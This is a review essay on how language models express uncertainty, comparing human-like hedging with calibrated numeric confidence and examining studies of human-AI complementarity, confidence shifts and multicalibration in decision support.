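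Ulmer and colleagues also report a finding that complicates the argument about vagueness. People tend to prefer expressing their own uncertainty in words but receiving other people's in numbers. A model that imitated human speakers would therefore express uncertainty in the form its users like less. Of the 53 papers on expressed uncertainty that the review examined, 61% used numbers, and only 19% tried to work phrases of doubt naturally into the answer.

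To find out whether current models are consistent, Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different imaginary situations. In one the model was an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another it was a suspect under interrogation. They measured how well the phrases fitted the answers with a statistic called Yule's Y. Let r₊ and w₊ be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the model gives with a phrase of certainty, and r₋ and w₋ the numbers it gives with a phrase of doubt. Then

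Y = (√(r₊w₋) − √(w₊r₋)) / (√(r₊w₋) + √(w₊r₋))

Suppose a model sounds certain in 40 answers, of which 36 are right, and doubtful in 25, of which 9 are right. Then Y is (24 − 6)/(24 + 6) = 0.6. It would be 1 if the model sounded certain only when right and doubtful only when wrong, and −1 if it did the opposite.

The models' scores ranged from perfect to strongly negative, and the calibration error of their stated percentages reached 44 points. The same model could do well in one situation and badly in another on identical questions. In the neutral setting, most models expressed doubt only in words, only in numbers, or not at all. When they had to speak as a citizen to a monarch, they almost always expressed doubt, often in both.

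People hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status, because it is polite. The models also hedge more with a monarch, which is human-like but makes them harder to understand, since a hedge may reflect either rank or doubt. People also sound surer than they are when they want to persuade someone. A model that copied all of this would pass on the social motives along with the vocabulary. Ulmer and colleagues ask only for "a degree of imitation", and their demand for consistency means leaving these habits out. The proposal is strongest as advice to use familiar phrases consistently, which a calibrated model can do whatever questions it is unsure about.

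### Trust that a hedge hasn't earned

One objection is that human-sounding doubt may make people trust a model more than they should. A model that outputs "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra" can sound as honest and self-aware as a person would, even if the hedge is unrelated to its chance of being wrong.

The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports this worry. All the phrases were in the first person, and the researchers balanced them across the questions, so that a question on which the model had low confidence was as likely to come with "I am sure" as with "I am not sure". The phrases therefore carried no information about the answers, but they still strongly affected people's estimates, so participants evidently took them at face value.

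In that experiment, "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answer, so the immediate danger was unfounded certainty. Hedging could cause harm later by protecting the model's reputation after wrong answers. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while speakers who hedged kept more of it. This is fair if a person hedges only when unsure, but a model that added "I may be wrong" to every answer could get the same protection without deserving it.

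The wording of a hedge also matters, and the more human wording isn't always better. Ulmer and colleagues report a 2016 study by Løhre and Teigen that compared "I am 60% certain" with "It is 60% certain". The first-person version seemed more agreeable and engaging, but the impersonal one seemed more trustworthy. For language models, Duan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) that showed that the wording of uncertainty affects both how much people trust a model and how far they rely on it. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a friendlier hedge will better help people judge when to rely on an answer.

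Supporters of human-like wording can reply that readers form an impression of how sure a model is even when its answers contain no hedges. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. The first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests that readers of such replies will often think the model is surer than it is.

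This reply is convincing as long as the hedges depend on confidence that tracks the model's errors. Developers can check this before release by counting how often the model is right when it uses each phrase. People readily believe these phrases, which is dangerous when the phrases are arbitrary, but also explains why matching them to confidence worked in the simulation.

Regular users might also learn how much confidence a model's phrases indicate, as they would with a colleague who says "definitely" too often. The model would then only need to use its phrases consistently, even if their meanings weren't the ordinary ones. But this learning may be slow or incomplete. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, people never fully worked out the different strengths and weaknesses of the AI agents they observed. This is a good reason for a model to use phrases in their ordinary sense from the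 start, especially with occasional users.

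## Is a partner with different doubts more useful?

A model with human-like doubts could be a less useful partner, even if people found it easier to interpret. One argument is that people are poor judges of their own chances of being right, so a model that copied their doubts would copy those misjudgments. Another is that partners who doubt different questions can make up for each other's weaknesses, a possibility Moore and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study.

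### How well do people judge their own chances?

People tend to be overconfident, especially on hard questions, but they are often underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, trace this "hard-easy effect" to a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. They write that the simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

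Suppose someone gets 75% right on an average test, and their confidence c moves only half as far from that figure as their accuracy a:

c = 0.75 + 0.5 × (a − 0.75)

They can misjudge their accuracy without vanity or wishful thinking. On a hard test where they get 55% right, their confidence is 65%, 10 points too high. On an easy test where they get 95% right, it is 85%, 10 points too low.

Language models show the same effect. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions, and on average the models were 88% confident and 79% right. To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, they also asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. They took the true probabilities from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one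 year, the models' average confidence was 34% and the true probability was 10%. Within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92%. The five reasoning models showed this human-like effect much more weakly and were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on this task, against 0.150 for the other six.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of three older models varied with difficulty even less than people's does. The comparison is rough, because the human figures came from a 2008 study by Moore and Healy that used different questions. When GPT-4o gave an answer and its confidence together, its ECE was 3 points on high-school biology, where it got 95% right, and 49 points on expert-level chemistry, where it got 35% right. Xu and colleagues then showed the models ten questions at a time and asked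 how many they could answer, without having them answer any. GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty more closely, as people's do, and its average ECE over nine sets of science questions fell from 23 points to 13, so in this case becoming more human-like improved calibration. However, a user can't tell from one estimate for ten questions which answer to check.

People can also be much better calibrated than models. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. People were 70% confident on average and were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Copying people's average confidence would have improved these models' calibration.

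Nevertheless, people's confidence on single questions was often wrong, and it varied more than their accuracy did. They got 81% right when they were completely certain and 54% right when they thought they had a 50% chance, so their accuracy fell only 27 points when their confidence fell 50. The confidence of GPT-4o and o1 varied too little, since their accuracy fell about 25 points when their confidence fell 10.

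Much of this error comes from confidence that is too high or too low overall, which a formula fitted to known answers can correct. In one example from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right 50% of the time and an AI 69%. A standard correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.158 to 0.052 for people and from 0.182 to 0.048 for the AI.

In the same data, even after the level of people's confidence was corrected, it was less informative about their own errors than the AI's confidence was about its errors. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.250. People's uncorrected confidence scored slightly worse, at 0.253. The best correction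 brought it to 0.222, which is 11% better than always stating 50%. The AI's best score was 0.174, which is 19% better than the 0.214 it would get by always stating its average accuracy.

Human miscalibration is therefore a weak objection to a model that doubts the same questions as people, because developers can correct the model's overall level of confidence. A stronger objection is that people are not very good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Their doubts are a mediocre guide to their own mistakes, and will usually be a worse guide to the mistakes of a model that fails on different questions.

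### What two partners can gain

Suppose a person and a model each miss 20 of 100 questions, and each is sure when right and unsure when wrong. The team uses the answer from whichever partner is sure. If both miss the same 20 questions, the team scores 80, no better than either partner alone. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the questions, and the team scores 96.

If the model is sure of every answer, the person can still get 96 by keeping the answers they are sure of and taking the model's answer to the rest. But this works only if the person knows perfectly which questions they can answer, and trusts that knowledge over a model that always sounds certain. If the team instead takes the more confident answer, and the person is never quite 100% confident, it always uses the model's answer and scores 80.

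If the person is sure of everything too, no rule based on confidence can help. The partners are both right on 64 questions and both wrong on four. On the other 32, one of them is right, but their confidence doesn't show which. Choosing by coin toss gets 16 of those right on average, for a total of 80.

| The two partners' misses | Who is sure, and when | How the team chooses | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
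| The same 20 | Each exactly when right | Follow whoever is sure | 80 |
| Independent | Each exactly when right | Follow whoever is sure | 96 |
| Independent | Person when right, model always | Person when sure, otherwise model | 96 |
| Independent | Person nearly sure when right, model always sure | Follow the more confident | 80 |
| Independent | Both always | Toss a coin when they disagree | 80 |

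A team can gain from members who make different errors, but only if at least one member's confidence helps distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Calibration alone isn't enough. A partner who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is calibrated, but that confidence is no more help in settling a disagreement than constant certainty would be.

The example also shows that different doubts are useful only if they reflect different errors. If both partners missed the same 20 questions and the model doubted 20 others at random, its doubts would be very different from the person's, but the team could not score above 80.

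### Combining imperfect confidence

Real confidence is never as informative as in the example. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out what a team can gain when both partners are noisy. In their model, each partner has a hidden score for every possible answer. Let a_H and a_M be the amounts by which the right answer's score exceeds a wrong one's, on average, for the human and the machine. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in their scores, so that a high ρ means they tend to be misled together. If the noise has a variance of 1 for both, the strength r of the best possible combination is given by

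r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)

On a question with two options, the team is right with probability Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 82% |
| 1 | 80% |

Even with independent noise, the team reaches 88% instead of the 96% in the idealised example, because neither partner's confidence perfectly predicts which of its answers are right.

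Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlations by having 145 people and five image-recognition programs classify pictures distorted by noise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people or two programs. A person and a program could therefore outperform two people or two programs, even when one partner was somewhat weaker. On the most distorted images, pairs of a person and a program got 74.8% right when the combination used both partners' confidence, and 67.4% when it used only their answers.

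Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be accurate and as independent of human judgement as possible, which they contrast with the aim of building models that mimic how people think. This is the most direct argument against human-likeness in this literature. However, the correlation they consider between partners covers answers as well as confidence, so their argument supports models that make different mistakes from people, and supports different doubts only to the extent that these follow from the different mistakes.

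*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit with language models. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the original. A program added up their votes, weighting each by the voter's confidence and by how much that voter had helped on earlier cases. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, yet adding a person improved every team of models.

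When the program ignored confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one. Yáñez and colleagues describe calibrated confidence as the condition for success, but they checked that accuracy rises with confidence, which is closer to discrimination. In a second test, on the distorted images, removing confidence made no difference to human-machine teams, so the benefit there seems to have come from combining different votes.

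### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

In these studies, a program combined the judgements after learning from cases with known answers how far to trust each partner. People who use a chatbot have to do this themselves. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the theory by Steyvers and colleagues assumes the partners' abilities and correlation are known, and that experiments typically fail to find complementarity, where a team outperforms both of its members.

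Many studies find that people perform better with AI than without it, but this is a much easier test. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2023) explains, if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can improve just by accepting all its answers. The team then does no better than the AI alone, and there is no obvious reason to involve the person, apart from ethics or law.

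Sun and colleagues' second experiment gives a more hopeful result. Participants answered a question, saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. If they started near the first experiment's 66%, they ended at about 72% to 73%, probably more accurate than at least two of the three models.

Different doubts seem to have contributed to this gain. The correlation between people's average confidence on a question and the models' was only 0.082, so unsure people received model answers of roughly average quality. Sun and colleagues estimate that unsure people would have gained less accuracy if the doubts had been more correlated, because the models' best answers would have gone to people who were already confident and had little room to improve.

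However, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. Their overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer, and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence, although seeing the confidence didn't significantly improve their accuracy. These models were badly overconfident, so the results don't show what well-calibrated confidence would do. But they do show that a partner with different doubts can make people more accurate and also more overconfident.

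### When people's confidence moves towards the AI's

A team can use a person's doubts only if the person keeps them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether working with an AI changes how confident people are in their own judgement. They asked 270 participants to predict from facts such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three stages of 40 predictions:

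1. Participants made predictions alone and gave their confidence in each.
2. They made predictions and gave their confidence, then saw the prediction and confidence of an AI that was 80% accurate and 80% confident on average.
3. They made predictions alone again.

Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's in the second stage and stayed closer to it in the third. This happened whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decision while they watched. When participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, the shift was smaller and was no longer clear in the third stage.

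The participants' accuracy, about 64%, did not change. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence towards the AI's made their calibration worse. Before they worked with the AI, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards the correlation was close to zero.

Teams tended to be less accurate when the participant was worse calibrated. When the AI was an equal partner, the team automatically took the prediction with the higher confidence, as in the fourth row of the worked example, and the correlation between a participant's ECE and the team's accuracy was −0.43. It was −0.22 when the AI was an adviser and the participant made the final decision. These correlations don't prove that the shift caused the errors, since participants who started out badly calibrated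 would also have made worse partners.

The experiment also had no group that worked without seeing an AI's confidence, so practice may explain part of the shift. A general rise in confidence is unlikely to explain all of it, because Li and colleagues report that some participants who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. They measured average confidence, which doesn't show whether people came to doubt the same questions as the AI.

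This last point affects how much the shift harms complementarity. If someone's confidence rises by the same amount on every question, the order of their answers from least to most certain stays the same, and a program with their record could correct for the rise. A rule that simply picks whichever of the two is more confident would pick the person too often. If the person instead copied the AI's confidence on each question, no later correction could recover their own information about where they were likely to be wrong.

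### Can people use doubts unlike their own?

Defenders of human-likeness can reply that people may ignore or misread a partner whose doubts seem strange. Users who expect a model to fail where people fail may dismiss its doubt about an easy question as a glitch. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) offers some evidence against this. In research it describes, people noticed and used an AI's advice more when its expertise complemented their own, though they did not always trust it more. But recognising that a partner knows about different topics is easier than interpreting its doubt on a particular question, and people in the experiments on mental models of AI never fully learned where an agent was strong. This objection matters most when a person combines the judgements, and very little when a program does.

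Another reply is that shared doubts can mark the really hard questions. In the worked example with independent misses, both partners are unsure on exactly the four questions that neither can answer. The team could pass these to an expert, which it couldn't do if it only checked which partner was surer.

But shared doubt is informative only if the model reaches it separately. Suppose 20% of questions are hard, and each partner doubts 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones. If one partner doubts a question, the chance that it is hard is

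(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

If both doubt it, and each would have done so regardless of the other, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.8²) / (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 80%

If the model only imitates the person's doubts, its doubt adds no evidence, so the chance stays at 50%. This reply therefore supports a model that often doubts the same questions as people because both find them hard, but it gives no reason to train a model to copy people's doubts.

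### When the model is far more accurate than the person

The two partners in the worked example were equally good. Suppose the model now gets 98 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while the person still gets 80, and their errors are independent. Picking the correct answer every time they disagreed would score 99.6, so the person can add at most 1.6 points.

That small gain is also hard to get. On average, only the person is right on 1.6 questions, and only the model is right on 19.6. If the person overruled the model in half of their disagreements, chosen at random, the team would score 89, much worse than the model alone.

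Even strong confidence isn't a good enough reason to overrule such a model. In Sun and colleagues' first experiment, people were right 81% of the time when they were completely certain. If a person with that record disagrees with a model that is right 98% of the time, the chance that the person is right is

(0.81 × 0.02) / (0.81 × 0.02 + 0.19 × 0.98) = 8%

The formula from Steyvers and colleagues gives a similar result. If the person is right 80% of the time and the model 95%, the best combination reaches 96.8% when their noise is independent and 95.1% when it has a correlation of 0.4. Most of the benefit of being different is lost when the model is this much more accurate than the person. Yáñez and colleagues note that a partner who is never wrong doesn't need a team, and they chose weaker language models for their experiment for this reason.

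The case for human-like doubts is also weaker when the model is much more capable than its users, because such doubts would understate its accuracy on questions that people find hard. Users might find this doubt familiar, but it would encourage them to overrule the model on the questions they themselves are most likely to get wrong.

A person can still help if the model's confidence picks out its rare errors. Suppose it is unsure on five of the 100 questions and gets three of them right. If the person is completely certain of a different answer to one of those five, and is as reliable there as elsewhere, the chance that the person is right is no longer 8% but

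(0.81 × 0.4) / (0.81 × 0.4 + 0.19 × 0.6) = 74%

The assumption about reliability is reasonable if the person has information that the model lacks, as a doctor who has examined the patient does. It fails if the model's remaining errors are on questions that almost nobody can answer. In that case, the model's doubt is a reason to consult an expert instead of the user.

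## Does calibrated confidence lead people to better decisions?

The usual argument for calibration is that it lets people judge when to rely on a model. This is correct if the model's confidence is all they have to go on. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, and failing to treat someone who would benefit is four times as bad as treating someone who wouldn't. If p is the chance of a benefit, treatment is better when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 0.2. With a calibrated model, the doctor gets the best average result by treating every patient whose predicted chance of benefit is above 0.2. If the model is overconfident, and only 10% of the patients it puts at 0.3 would benefit, the same rule leads the doctor to treat all of those patients, 90% of them without benefit.

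But doctors also have their own opinion of the patient, and often information that the model lacks. They have to combine these with the model's confidence, and experiments have found that calibrated confidence doesn't always help them do it.

### When trust follows confidence but accuracy doesn't rise

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from eight facts about a person in the 1994 US census data whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction, received some information about the model, and then chose between their prediction and the model's. Half of them saw the model's well-calibrated confidence, expressed as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people.

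Participants who didn't see the model's confidence relied on the model about equally often in every case. Those who saw it relied on the model much more when its confidence was above 80%, even if they had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the model's prediction. Showing the confidence therefore affected trust as people usually argue it will, but it didn't make final predictions significantly more accurate.

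A model's low confidence is a reason for people to prefer their own answer only if they are more likely than the model to be right on that case. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. When the model's confidence was high, participants mostly agreed with it already, so following it more often made little difference.

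The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status, the most useful fact, from it and telling participants that it lacked this fact. This made no clear difference, but the model was almost as accurate without marital status (83% against 84% on ordinary cases), so the fact probably helped people little either. The study was also small, with 36 people who saw the model's confidence and 36 who didn't, and could easily have missed a modest gain.

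### Why exaggerated confidence helped

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) showed people advice with deliberately inflated confidence. Participants answered two-option questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether someone earned more than $50,000. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker.

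The researchers began by showing people the original advice, apart from a little random noise:

| Task | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone, without noise | How often people changed their response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 64% | 76% | 90% | 52% |
| Cities | 71% | 77% | 88% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 76% | 78% | 35% |
| Income | 70% | 74% | 78% | 48% |

People improved with the advice but would usually have done better still by copying it. Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to build a statistical model of how people react to advice, and then searched for the display that would make people's final answers best. Let A be the log-odds of the advice, which is positive for one option and negative for the other. The displayed probability is

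g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A) × (α|A| + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the advice is unchanged. A higher β raises the confidence shown without changing the recommended option. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, 60% confidence is shown as 80%, and 90% confidence is shown as 96%.

The researchers then recruited 50 new participants in the United States for each task and showed each person either the original advice or the exaggerated version. Exaggeration raised final accuracy and confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated the experiment with British participants, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with exaggerated advice on the paintings and 1.7 points higher on the cities.

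It helped because the advice was more accurate than the people, who ignored it about half the time. Suppose that, on the paintings, a person is right 64% of the time, the advice is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the advice is right in about 84% of cases. A person who follows the advice in ten more disagreements, even ten chosen at random, therefore gains about eight right answers and loses about two. The gains were also larger on the paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate.

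So people did better because the exaggerated confidence persuaded them to take the advice, even though it gave them worse information about which advice to doubt. If the person had been right 90% of the time and the advice 64%, the same exaggeration would have led to worse decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues point out that advice should be underconfident when people give it too much weight. With chatbots, too much weight may be a more common problem than too little, since participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues overestimated language models' accuracy.

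The benefit might not last, either. Participants never learned which of their answers were right, so they could not discover the exaggeration. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that with repeated experience, people learn to adjust both how much they trust an AI overall and how much weight they give to differences in its confidence. Someone who keeps seeing "96%" on answers that are right 90% of the time may start to read it as 90%. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method misleads users and do not recommend it for practical use.

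The researchers produced the advice by averaging earlier participants' answers, not by using an AI. The advice was therefore fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074, and human-like, because it was least sure where people had been split or unsure. Even with advice that had both properties, people fell well short of what they could have achieved.

### A calibrated model that hides the best decision

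The people in these experiments may have used the models' confidence badly. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved in 2023 that even a sensible person can fail to make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated model, however much they practice.

By "sensible" they mean that more confidence never makes the person less willing to act. If a doctor would treat a patient when the doctor and the model both have a confidence of 0.7, the doctor would also treat at 0.8, other things being equal. Suppose the following four kinds of patient are equally common:

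| Model's confidence in a benefit | Doctor's confidence in a benefit | Actual chance of a benefit | Best decision | Best sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | low | 0.70 | treat | don't treat |
| 0.4 | high | 0.10 | don't treat | don't treat |
| 0.6 | low | 0.25 | don't treat | don't treat |
| 0.6 | high | 0.95 | treat | treat |

The model is perfectly calibrated. The average chance of a benefit is (0.70 + 0.10)/2 = 0.4 among patients it scores at 0.4, and (0.25 + 0.95)/2 = 0.6 among those it scores at 0.6. The doctor's confidence is also slightly informative, since 52.5% of patients in the "high" group would benefit, compared with 47.5% in the "low" group.

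The best possible rule is right (0.70 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.95)/4 = 82.5% of the time. But it treats the patients in the first row and not those in the second or third, where one confidence is higher than in the first row and the other is the same. A sensible doctor who treated the patients in the first row would have to treat everyone. The doctor does best by treating only those in the last row, which is right (0.30 + 0.90 + 0.75 + 0.95)/4 = 72.5% of the time.

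Such a pattern could arise if the doctor misreads evidence that the model doesn't see. Suppose the model knows only the patient's age, and gives the treatment a 0.4 chance of working for older patients and 0.6 for younger ones. The doctor also sees a blood test, and takes a positive result as a good sign. This is correct for younger patients, but for older patients a positive result means the treatment will probably fail. The model's probabilities are exactly right for each age group, so it could not do better with the information it has.

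The model is still useful. Following the model alone would be right 60% of the time and following the doctor alone 52.5%, so even the sensible rule clearly improves on both. The theorem proves that infinitely many such situations exist, but it doesn't show how often they arise in practice.

### What joint monotonicity guarantees

The table lacks joint monotonicity because higher confidence sometimes goes with a lower chance of benefit. When the model's confidence is 0.4, the chance of benefit falls from 0.70 to 0.10 as the doctor's confidence rises from low to high.

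If joint monotonicity holds exactly, some sensible rule is as good as the best rule of all. If it holds approximately, the loss is limited. Let α be the largest drop in the chance of a benefit from one group of patients to another in which neither confidence is lower (the formal definition also allows the exclusion of a small share of cases). Let u(t, y) be the value of making decision t when the outcome is y, with 1 for treating or benefiting and 0 for not. Then a sensible rule exists whose average value falls short of the best by at most

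α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

If a right decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, the bracket equals 2.5, so a largest drop of 0.02 would reduce accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The drop in the table is 0.6, which gives a useless limit of 150 points, while the real loss is 10. The limit also applies only to the best sensible rule, which the person still has to find.

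Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that engineers can secure the property through multicalibration, meaning calibration within each of several groups of cases. Here the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. In the example, the system would work like this:

1. The doctor states a confidence before seeing the model's.
2. The system looks up how often earlier patients with that combination of confidences benefited.
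3. It displays that frequency in place of the model's original number. If the doctor's confidence is low, 0.4 becomes 0.70 and 0.6 becomes 0.25. If it is high, 0.4 becomes 0.10 and 0.6 becomes 0.95.

The doctor can now treat everyone above 0.5 and be right 82.5% of the time. The general proof is short. Suppose the displayed confidence is within α/2 of the true frequency in every group. Take two groups with displayed confidences b′ ≤ b″ and true frequencies P′ and P″. Then

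P′ ≤ b′ + α/2 ≤ b″ + α/2 ≤ P″ + α

so no drop can exceed α.

With multicalibration, however, the displayed number already takes the doctor's opinion into account, so the doctor should follow it without adjusting it. A doctor with low confidence who saw 0.70 might be tempted to lower it, which would count the same opinion twice. The system also needs records for every level of the doctor's confidence, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many records. Records from one group of doctors may not suit a doctor who makes different mistakes.

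Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested whether real advice satisfies joint monotonicity, using 15,063 answers from 471 people that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected on the same four tasks. The property almost held on the cities task, with a single violation. This was the only task on which people with advice separated the two outcomes better than the advice did alone. Violations were worst on the income task, where the largest drop was 0.30. Expected calibration error (ECE) was a much weaker sign of this problem, at 0.109 for income and 0.084 for the paintings.

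The four tasks differ in many ways, so they can't establish that joint monotonicity caused the better result, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution. But the data show that human-likeness doesn't guarantee joint monotonicity. The advice on all four tasks was an average of human answers, and joint monotonicity clearly failed on three of them.

### The card game

For a direct test, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, invented a game in which they could control joint monotonicity. They recruited 703 people, of whom 302 supplied data for multicalibration and the rest were split into four groups of about 100. Each participant played 24 rounds:

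1. The game showed 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, and picked a card at random from the whole pile.
2. The participant stated a confidence that the picked card was red and guessed its colour.
3. The participant saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, and could revise both answers.
4. The game revealed the card, and the participant won or lost a point, worth £0.12.

The AI was calibrated by design. It gave each confidence value for two piles of cards, one with more red cards than that value implied and the other with fewer by the same amount, so the errors cancelled out.

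The researchers controlled joint monotonicity through their choice of the 21 cards. They chose fairly for one group. For another, they pushed the share of red cards away from the AI's confidence, which exaggerated the difference between the two piles. For the other two groups, they pulled the share towards the AI's confidence and often past it. Suppose the AI's confidence is 46% and the two piles contain 20 and 40 red cards. With the strength of bias the researchers used, a participant in the "pulled" groups would see about 12 red cards out of 21 from the first pile and about 7 from the second. Seeing more red cards would then mean that the pile contained fewer, as with the older patients' blood test.

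The fourth group saw cards chosen in the same way as the third, but their AI's confidence was multicalibrated on people's own.

| Cards shown | Largest violation of joint monotonicity | ECE of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen fairly | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Pushed away from the AI's confidence | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Pulled towards the AI's confidence | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Pulled towards it, with a multicalibrated AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |

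The third group's result shows that a model can be calibrated and close to its user's confidence and still violate joint monotonicity. People's initial confidence generally matched the share of red cards they saw, so moving that share towards the AI's confidence should have brought people's confidence closer to the AI's. This is an inference from the design, because the study didn't measure the similarity. Yet this group had the worst violations of joint monotonicity, and its AI had the lowest ECE of the three that used the original model.

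Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured performance by how often participants' final guess was the more common colour in the pile, because the card's colour was partly luck. When participants first guessed the less common colour, those in the first two groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third. The statistical evidence for this difference was very strong.

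It is less clear that joint monotonicity caused the difference. Choosing different cards also changed what people knew and which piles were misleading. In the third group, the AI disagreed with people's first guesses less often, so it had fewer chances to correct them. The theorem doesn't explain the difference either, because the best sensible rule would have done almost as well in the third group as in the others, but people in that group fell further short of what was possible.

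The fourth group gives a cleaner comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the third's and only the AI's numbers changed. The gain was 0.02, or two percentage points, both for participants who started with the right colour and for those who started with the wrong one. The odds that the gain was real were over 100 to 1 for those who started right, but only about 2.6 to 1 for those who started wrong. Multicalibration had only cut the largest violation from 0.20 to 0.12, and the researchers expect a larger gain from more data or finer adjustments. For now, two points is the best estimate of the effect of changing only the AI's confidence.

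### Learning when to follow the model

Joint monotonicity might matter more over time by making a model easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares how much a learner loses while finding the best rule by trial and error.

Suppose people have four levels of confidence and the AI has 13, as in the card game. Without joint monotonicity, knowing what to do at one combination reveals nothing about the next, so the learner must work out all 52 separately. With it, the learner needs only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, above which to act. If H and B are the numbers of levels for the human and the AI, the total loss over T decisions grows as follows:

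- Without joint monotonicity, some situations cost any learner at least on the order of √(H × B × T).
- With it, a simple method loses at most on the order of √(H × T × log T).

The second expression does not depend on the number of AI levels, so a model could report its confidence in arbitrarily fine steps without becoming harder to learn.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on the answers from the card game and the four older tasks. Algorithms that assumed joint monotonicity had smaller losses while learning than one that did not, except on the income task. Joint monotonicity never held perfectly, but the algorithms needed only a weaker condition, that the outcome becomes more likely as the AI's confidence rises at each level of the person's confidence. The income data did not meet even this condition.

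These tests had no human learners. *Learning to Trust* shows that people can adapt to an AI's confidence, but it doesn't show that they adapt as efficiently as an algorithm with a perfect memory. The theory also assumes the learner always finds out what the right decision would have been. This is true for a card player, but a doctor who withholds a treatment may never learn whether it would have worked.

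### What researchers test instead

Most work on language models' uncertainty doesn't measure people's decisions. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 methods for estimating uncertainty whose developers all presented them as ways to help users. It also examined the 22 benchmarks that each appeared in at least two of the methods' papers.

They found that 17 of the 22 benchmarks tested factual questions or common sense, whereas only 6.3% of the queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, were factual questions. Fifteen used multiple choice, which real users rarely use. Only two had a realistic purpose, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard, and both consisted of real Google searches. A bad decision would not have had serious consequences on any of the 22.

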